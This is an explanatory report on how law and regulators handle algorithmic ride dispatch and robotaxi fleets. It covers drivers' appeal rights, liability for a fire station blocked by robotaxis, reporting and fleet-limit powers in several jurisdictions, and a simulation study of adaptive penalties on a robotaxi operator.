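A driver generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until the driver's country has written it into national law. A driver in Berlin therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which applies directly. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, but Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive.

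### The AI Act and rules outside Europe

The EU AI Act's high-risk uses of AI at work include allocating tasks based on a person's individual behaviour or personal traits. A dispatch system that uses only the locations of cars and passengers wouldn't fit this description, but one that uses a driver's past refusals to decide who gets a trip probably would.

Group profiles like those in DiDi's ProfiLLM would be harder to classify. A company could argue that they describe groups rather than individuals, but that argument is weak if it groups drivers by their behaviour. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people.

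Uber may struggle to argue that its system falls outside this category. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors that the company targets trips at drivers partly according to their behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires high-risk systems to have risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, among other things. Logs that record why the system chose one driver over another could help drivers. A log of only completed matches wouldn't help a driver who received no offer.

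China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover dispatch. Companies that use algorithms to schedule work must protect workers' pay and rest. They must also set up and improve their methods for assigning orders, calculating pay and applying penalties. These rules regulate the system's design more directly than Article 22 does, but give individual drivers less precise rights than the Platform Work Directive.

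Other countries may adopt similar protections through a convention of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) reports that the convention covers platform workers whatever their employment status. According to National Law Review, the convention requires written explanations and human review of decisions on pay and suspension. It binds only countries that ratify it.

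### What a usable appeal needs

The operator can't reverse a match once another driver has completed the trip, but a reviewer can correct the data behind the decision and compensate the driver who contested it. The suggested times below are shorter than the directive's two weeks because a driver can lose more trips every day until an error is corrected.

| Disputed decision | What the operator keeps | Who can act | Target |
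|---|---|---|---|
| A trip went to someone else | All candidate matches, their weights and the learned values used | A reviewer who can correct the driver's record and order payment | 2 days |
| Repositioning advice led to a long wait | The advice, how many drivers received it, and the predicted and actual waits | A reviewer who can pay for the wasted drive | 2 days |
| A suspension | The evidence, the name of the person who approved it and the driver's reply | A senior reviewer who took no part in the original decision | 1 day |

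These logs record where drivers go, so the operator should delete them once the appeal period ends. It should also remove other drivers' names from explanations.

The operator can test reviewers, as it can test remote assistance staff, by mixing in some decisions it knows are wrong. If reviewers approve them, the reviews are as symbolic as those the Amsterdam court criticised. The operator should also avoid judging reviewers by how many decisions they uphold.

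### Testing the appeal on an invented case

Marta drives in Turin. One week she receives 70 offers instead of her usual 90, and she asks why. The log shows that she refused four offers the previous Thursday, and that the software then lowered its estimate of her chance of accepting a trip from 90% to 60%.

The reviewer picks one trip that Marta lost. This simplified dispatcher scores each match by multiplying its value by the chance that the driver will accept. Marta was closer, so her match had a value of 10, while the other driver's had a value of 9 and an 80% chance of acceptance.

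| Estimated chance that Marta accepts | Marta's score | Other driver's score | Who gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as recorded | 6.0 | 7.2 | The other driver |
| 85%, after correction | 8.5 | 7.2 | Marta |

The operator can therefore tell Marta, "You were closer, but four recorded refusals lowered your score. You would have received this offer if we had estimated your chance of accepting it at above 72%." Marta can check this explanation, and she replies that she refused only one trip. The technical log shows that her app had frozen during the other three. The reviewer deletes the three false refusals, which raises the estimate to 85%.

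Engineers then rerun the week's batches with the corrected estimate and find that Marta would have received 14 more offers. She could have taken only ten of them, because the other four overlapped with each other or with trips she drove. At an average of €9, the ten trips come to €90. This is an estimate, since each extra trip would have left her in a different place and changed her later offers, but it is a reasonable basis for payment. The drivers who received those trips keep their money.

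If the operator had taken two more weeks to correct the error, Marta could have lost about 28 more offers. Engineers should also search for other drivers whose frozen apps produced false refusals, because most of them won't know they have a reason to appeal.

The remaining six missing offers came from an increase in the number of drivers, so the reviewer has no mistake to fix. Marta's representatives could still raise the issue in the evaluation that the directive requires every two years and ask whether the platform should limit recruitment when waits are already long.

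The result should also change if Marta did refuse all four trips, but did so because the pick-ups were beyond a flooded underpass. The records would then be correct, but lowering her score would pressure her to drive through the water next time. The directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts workers' safety at risk. The reviewer should therefore be able to exclude safety-related refusals from the estimate and report the underpass to the staff who can close it to the rest of the fleet.

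## Reporting to regulators and accepting limits on the fleet

Someone waiting for a fire engine that robotaxis have blocked depends on regulators to find out what happened and, if necessary, to limit the fleet. A driver who loses work can appeal to the platform that sends her trips, but the person waiting has no account with the operator and may not know its name.

### Who answers for a blocked road

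Suppose a concert ends and a ride-hailing platform takes 40 bookings for one pick-up point on the street outside a fire station. It passes them to a robotaxi operator, whose dispatch agent accepts them all, although the street has room for only six waiting cars. The city closed the far end of the street that afternoon without telling the operator, so the cars can't drive through. They stop in a line and request help, and a remote-assistance contractor takes 11 minutes to answer. None of the cars hits anything, but a fire engine leaves the station 14 minutes late.

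| Party | Its part in the delay | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designed the cars to stop and wait when the road is blocked | Each car stopped safely |
| Operator | Sent 40 cars to a street with room for six | The platform chose the pick-up point, and the map showed a way out |
| Platform | Gave 40 passengers the same pick-up point | It doesn't control the cars |
| Contractor | Answered after 11 minutes | The operator paid for too few staff |
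| City | Didn't report the closure | It didn't send the cars |

Every defence is at least partly true, but the operator's is the weakest, because it knew how many cars were on their way and could have refused the seventh booking. If the platform runs the dispatch system, as Uber does when it guides the matching and repositioning of other companies' driverless cars, then the platform's defence is the weakest for the same reason. If the cars came from two operators, only the city or a shared system could have counted them all.

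A court can divide compensation among several parties, but that may take years, and a regulator needs one organisation it can contact on the evening of an incident. The law could hold the company that controls dispatch responsible first, then let it recover money from the other parties.

American law doesn't clearly do this. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a bill that would give a driverless truck's manufacturer the human driver's duties in the "real-time driving task", while leaving liability to the courts. Even a similar rule for robotaxis wouldn't settle the invented case, since the decision to send 40 cars isn't part of driving any of them. According to Short (2026), in *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook*, the two companies are also lobbying for broad immunity from lawsuits in the next federal transport bill.

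### California's divided authority

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. Cities run the streets, the kerbs and usually the fire service, but they don't license the fleet. Covington notes that the DMV's April 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

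After the concert, the DMV would therefore deal with the manufacturer that holds the deployment permit, and the commission would deal with the company that carries the passengers. At Waymo these are the same company. Where they differ, the DMV could lack direct authority over a platform that runs the dispatch agent. The city could send an emergency geofencing directive while the cars were still there and complain to both agencies afterwards.

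The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires several records of what a fleet does, but most describe one car at a time.

| Record | Timing | What it would contain after the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | The company forwards it within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority | One notice for each car that an officer saw break a traffic rule |
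| Immobilisation report | Quarterly | Only the cars that a person had to retrieve or drive away |
| Crash report | Same deadlines as the federal report | Nothing |
| Mileage report | Quarterly | Each car's total miles, without separating the empty ones |

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue the first of these, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. It is a report to the DMV and carries no fine under the rules. The officer must record the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, but doesn't have to record how many other cars from the same fleet were there. If the cars in the line had all stopped legally, an officer would have no violation to record.

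An analyst could learn more from the immobilisation reports, because a commercial fleet has to give the time and coordinates of each case. The analyst could find, for example, ten cars stuck on one street on the same evening. But the data might take three months to arrive, and it wouldn't include a car that blocked a fire station for 14 minutes and then drove away by itself.

The DMV can fill some of these gaps by sending the company a preliminary information notice, which may follow a credible report from a city or the public. The department can ask for every incident of the same type, the software version and the steps taken to prevent another incident. The notice is probably the best tool for a dispatch failure, because it can cover the whole fleet. But someone has to suspect a pattern first, so the rule will be more useful to cities that keep good records of blocked fire engines.

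### Powers to shrink a fleet

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can respond to a problem without closing a company's whole service. It may reduce the number of cars the company runs each day in a given area, shorten its hours, exclude some roads or weather, or require a person in each car. The DMV describes these as targeted restrictions for public safety. The company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that show it has fixed the problem.

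A daily limit on cars wouldn't necessarily prevent the blocked street. If the DMV cut the fleet in that district from 200 cars a day to 100, the dispatch agent could still send 40 of them to the fire station at once. A limit of six cars at any one time would work much better. The DMV could probably impose such a limit, because its list of possible restrictions isn't exhaustive.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The section on immediate restrictions refers to hazards from "testing", although it belongs to the rules for commercial service. A company might dispute that wording, but another section allows immediate suspension for hazards from commercial service.

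The department may refuse a manufacturer's application if a contractor's act or omission creates an unreasonable risk, and it may suspend the manufacturer's permit if a contractor gave the department misleading information. In the invented case, the department could suspend the permit if the remote-assistance company reported an average response time of 20 seconds but left out the 11-minute wait.

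### Federal crash reports and the bills in Congress

The main federal reporting duty comes from the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use in the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused certain injuries or damage. Since June 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. They need to report less severe crashes only if property damage exceeds a threshold.

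A blocked fire engine doesn't trigger a report, because there is no crash. If a stoppage like the one in Wuhan happened in the United States, NHTSA might receive reports of several rear-end collisions, but the operator wouldn't have to mention in any of them that a hundred cars had stopped at once.

The order also doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or mileage. Suppose fleet A reports 20 crashes over 10 million miles and fleet B reports 10 over 2 million. B's crash rate is 2.5 times A's, but A would look worse from the crash reports alone, because they wouldn't have to include the mileage. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The written account is the most likely of the three to mention other cars from the fleet nearby.

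Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports mandatory crash reporting as essential to NHTSA's work. If NHTSA withdraws its reporting order, California requires companies to keep sending the same crash reports to the DMV under the June 2025 terms.

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, could change this arrangement. It would bar states from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part", according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). It would also create a federal crash database and stop states from demanding the same crash data separately. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) adds that, under an earlier draft, the database would replace NHTSA's order and be open to state and local agencies. It is unclear how much of its power California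 would keep, since a company could call a limit on its fleet a partial prohibition. The state might more easily keep requiring reports of immobilised cars, because they aren't crash data.

The bill that made more progress in the spring covers only commercial vehicles. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) has a misleading title, because the 62–2 vote it describes, on 22 May, took place in a committee, not the full House. The committee responsible for car safety had left major provisions on driverless vehicles out of its own bill. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reports that in mid-June senators were still writing their version of the wider highway bill, with a deadline of 30 September.

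### China's freeze on new permits

In late April 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits across the robotaxi industry after the Wuhan stoppage. Companies couldn't add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter more cities, according to the Reuters account in The Standard. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and three ministries didn't immediately answer its questions. Existing services outside Wuhan continued, and Pony.ai and WeRide both said their robotaxi services were running normally.

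The freeze has ended. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, again relies on unnamed sources for its claim that permits resumed gradually after a review finished in late June, but it names one company, Momenta, that received a permit for trials in Shenzhen. On 26 October the carmaker XPeng announced a permit covering the whole of Guangzhou, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that the permit allows XPeng to carry paying passengers, a stage that companies regard as the last major test before full commercial approval.

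A freeze on the whole industry makes sense while nobody knows whether other fleets share the fault. But it also penalises companies that did nothing wrong, and it doesn't affect the cars already on the road. The larger problem is that permits resumed while the cause was unpublished, so other operators had no public findings to check their own systems against.

### Operator licences in the United Kingdom

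The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to making one organisation responsible for each kind of failure. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how a vehicle drives. When nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The regulator can fine either organisation, order it to correct a failure, or withdraw its authorisation or licence.

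The licensed operator would be mainly responsible for the blocked street, even if every car had driven perfectly. A platform that only passed on the bookings might not need such a licence, so the operator's contract with it should specify who limits the number of cars at a pick-up point. This will soon matter. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) describes tests in which Baidu supplies the cars and Uber and Lyft are the platforms.

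The Act also gives local authorities more power than California's cities have. A company can get a permit that exempts an automated passenger service from the usual taxi rules, but the local licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi or private hire service. In London that authority is Transport for London. Much of the system still depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots earlier.

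### The EU's road-traffic category

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component is a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A system that controls a city's traffic lights could qualify. An ordinary dispatch agent probably doesn't, because its purpose is to serve passengers and its operator doesn't manage the road. The cars' driving software comes mainly under vehicle approval law.

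A learned system that an operator adds to keep its cars off emergency routes can therefore be closer to a safety component than the dispatcher that sent them there. A simple fixed check on the number of cars might not count as AI. In a fleet with human drivers, the dispatcher may still be high-risk under the Act's separate category for work.

For systems that do qualify, the Act defines an incident more broadly than NHTSA's order does. Providers must report serious incidents, including those that lead indirectly to death or serious harm to health, so delaying a fire engine could count even without a crash.

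But these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic and work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review gives both dates. Until then, an EU city that wants reports of blocked streets has to rely on national law or the conditions in an operator's permit.

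The table compares how each system would treat the street outside the fire station.

| Place | Who answers first | Report required | What the authorities can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer with the DMV permit, and the passenger carrier | Cars that someone had to retrieve | Cars, area, hours and roads |
| US federal government | Nobody, because there was no crash | None under the crash order | Vehicles with a safety defect |
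| China | The operator, judging by Wuhan | Unclear from public accounts | Local services and new permits |
| United Kingdom, once the Act applies fully | The licensed operator | Depends on the regulations and the licence | The licence, and where the service may run |
| European Union | Depends on national law | Serious incidents, if the dispatcher is high-risk | Mostly a matter for national permits |

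### Charging for empty miles

Empty driving is a different kind of problem because it builds up without any single incident. Hubbard reported that the share of Waymo's California miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. For every mile with a rider, the cars therefore drove about 0.92 empty miles, up from about 0.70, so the same amount of passenger travel put 13% more robotaxi miles on the road.

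A regulator could charge operators for empty miles. At 50 cents per empty mile, an operator would pay about 46 cents for each mile with a rider at the higher rate of empty driving and 35 cents at the lower one. It might respond by repositioning its cars less. But it might also refuse distant pick-ups, which would leave quiet districts with worse service, or park more cars at the kerb. The regulator therefore has to know how the operator will respond, which it can't learn from mileage totals.

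*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, November 2026) simulates this kind of response, though for high prices and poor local service instead of empty driving. It models 850 robotaxis in southern Manhattan from 3 pm to 9 pm, using demand, fares and travel times from taxi records for one day in September 2013. A learned agent sets the fares in 12 districts and repositions idle cars every three minutes to maximise profit after penalties. Travellers choose between a robotaxi and public transport.

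The first penalty applied to fares more than 20% above the historical level, and was calculated by multiplying the excess over that threshold by a fixed dollar amount. With a multiplier of $10, the highest setting, an operator that offered a traveller a fare 50% above the historical level paid $3 ($10 × 0.3). Without a penalty, the operator offered excessive fares to 22% of travellers. The share fell to 17% with a multiplier of $1, 6% with $5 and 1% with $10. At the $10 setting, the operator's profit fell by 2.3%, and it paid only $28 in penalties over the six hours because it had almost stopped offering such fares.

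Travellers gained on average, but the number who gave up after waiting too long rose from 309 to 667. At busy times, high fares had discouraged some people from requesting a car. When the operator lowered fares, more people requested one, and the fleet had no spare cars to send.

### A regulator that learns

The second penalty applied when robotaxis carried less than 60% of all travellers starting in a district:

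penalty per district every three minutes = penalty level × (0.60 − share served)

At the maximum penalty level of $200, a district where robotaxis served 45% of travellers cost the operator $30 every three minutes, or $600 an hour. The researchers compared fixed penalty levels with a learned regulator that set a separate level for each district every hour. The regulator's score fell with each shortfall in service and each increase in the penalty level, which favoured the smallest penalty that worked. A weight determined how much high penalties lowered the score.

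| | No penalty | Adaptive, average level $22 | Adaptive, average level $177 | Fixed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts below the target | 26% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Average fare, relative to historical fares | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repositioning trips | 1,923 | 2,128 | 2,062 | 2,078 |
| Penalties paid | $0 | $1,114 | $9,230 | $9,710 |
| Profit after penalties | $129,500 | $124,000 | $117,400 | $118,300 |

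The study's main result is that adaptive penalties improved the regulator's score by 15.6% compared with a fixed penalty of the same average size, $22. The scoring formula implies an average service shortfall of about 4.5 percentage points with adaptive penalties, 5.5 with the fixed one and 6.8 with none. The improvement depends on how much the regulator dislikes high penalties. Having no penalty scored best when that dislike was strongest, and the maximum fixed penalty scored slightly better than the adaptive one when it was weakest.

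No version eliminated the shortfall. In the evening the fleet was already about 97% busy, so the operator had almost no idle cars to move. The learned regulator lowered its penalties at those hours because they had little effect. With 1,250 cars and the same weight that had produced the average level of $22, the share of districts below the target fell from 19% to 9%, but each car was busy less of the time and more travellers left public transport.

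Repositioning trips rose by 11% under the milder adaptive penalty, which may be the most important result for a city worried about congestion. The operator served quiet districts better partly by sending more empty cars to them. A city that charged for both poor service and empty driving would therefore penalise the operator for some of the trips that improved service. The study can't show whether the extra trips would slow traffic, because its travel times don't change with the number of cars.

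### What a real regulator can take from the simulation

The simulated regulator and operator trained together for 20,000 episodes, each covering the same six hours. A real regulator can't practise on a city this way. The simulation had only one operator and gave every traveller the option of public transport. A real operator might lobby, sue or leave the city.

Even the simulated operator's responses aren't fully reliable. At the two lower fare penalties, an agent trained without the penalty earned slightly more than one trained with it. Kügler and colleagues suggest that large penalties early in training had made the agent too cautious. A real company with good analysts would probably find the more profitable strategy, so small penalties may change behaviour less in practice than in the simulation.

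The law is another obstacle. California's DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit, while the learned regulator changed its penalties every hour. A city could perhaps publish a formula in advance, as some toll roads do, so that operators could check and contest each charge. In the study, changing penalties every three hours still scored better than the matching fixed penalty, so a slower schedule wouldn't lose all the benefit.

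The simulation is more useful for choosing the type of rule than for setting dollar amounts. A simple fixed penalty seems enough for excessive fares. A service target should take account of how many cars are free, since raising the target from 70% to 80% made the operator pay more without making travellers better off. Regulators should also measure trips served as a share of all travellers in a district, including those who choose public transport, as the study does. If it had counted only requests for robotaxis, the operator could have met the target by raising fares until fewer people requested rides.

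A real city could start with a small fixed charge in a few districts and measure waits, fares and empty miles before and after. It would need data that operators don't always want to provide.

### City control and confidential data

Operators want uniform rules because a trip can cross several cities, and a company can't easily build a different car for each. Supporters of federal legislation make the same argument against what they call a patchwork of state rules. Covington also points out that some of California's equipment requirements, such as a voice link for emergency crews, may conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

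The argument is strong for the design of the car but weak for the number of cars on a street. A dispatch system already handles different fares, demand and road closures in every district, so it can also store a limit of six cars for one street and twenty for another. A different message format in every city would cause real difficulty, but a state or national standard could set the format and let each city choose its own limits.

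Cities want more control because they deal with the consequences. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent hours on the phone to Waymo but had no authority to reduce its fleet. A 2024 California bill, SB 915, would have let cities license robotaxi services, but it didn't pass. With full local control, a city council could keep robotaxis out to protect local taxi companies, or ban them from wealthy streets and push the traffic onto poorer ones. Britain's requirement for local consent carries some of the same risk.

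Operators also have legitimate reasons to keep data confidential. A rival that knew where a company's idle cars waited could copy its demand forecasts, and a passenger's trip records could reveal a home address or visits to a clinic. FreightWaves also reports a concern that data held by states can leak through public records requests, a risk that a single federal database would reduce.

These reasons don't apply equally to all data. The time and place at which a stopped car blocked an ambulance reveal very little about a company's strategy, and the ambulance crew already knows both. Waymo's claim that the number of stops during the blackout was a trade secret is therefore hard to justify.

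A city could receive the details of blocked streets within a day and publish totals by district each month, but it would have to protect passengers' identities. Empty miles by district and hour are enough to calculate a charge, so the city wouldn't need records of individual trips. If it doubted the totals, an auditor could check a sample of the original records at the operator's office. The operator would still have to reveal some things it would rather keep private, such as which districts it serves badly, because the city can't set a fair service target without that information.
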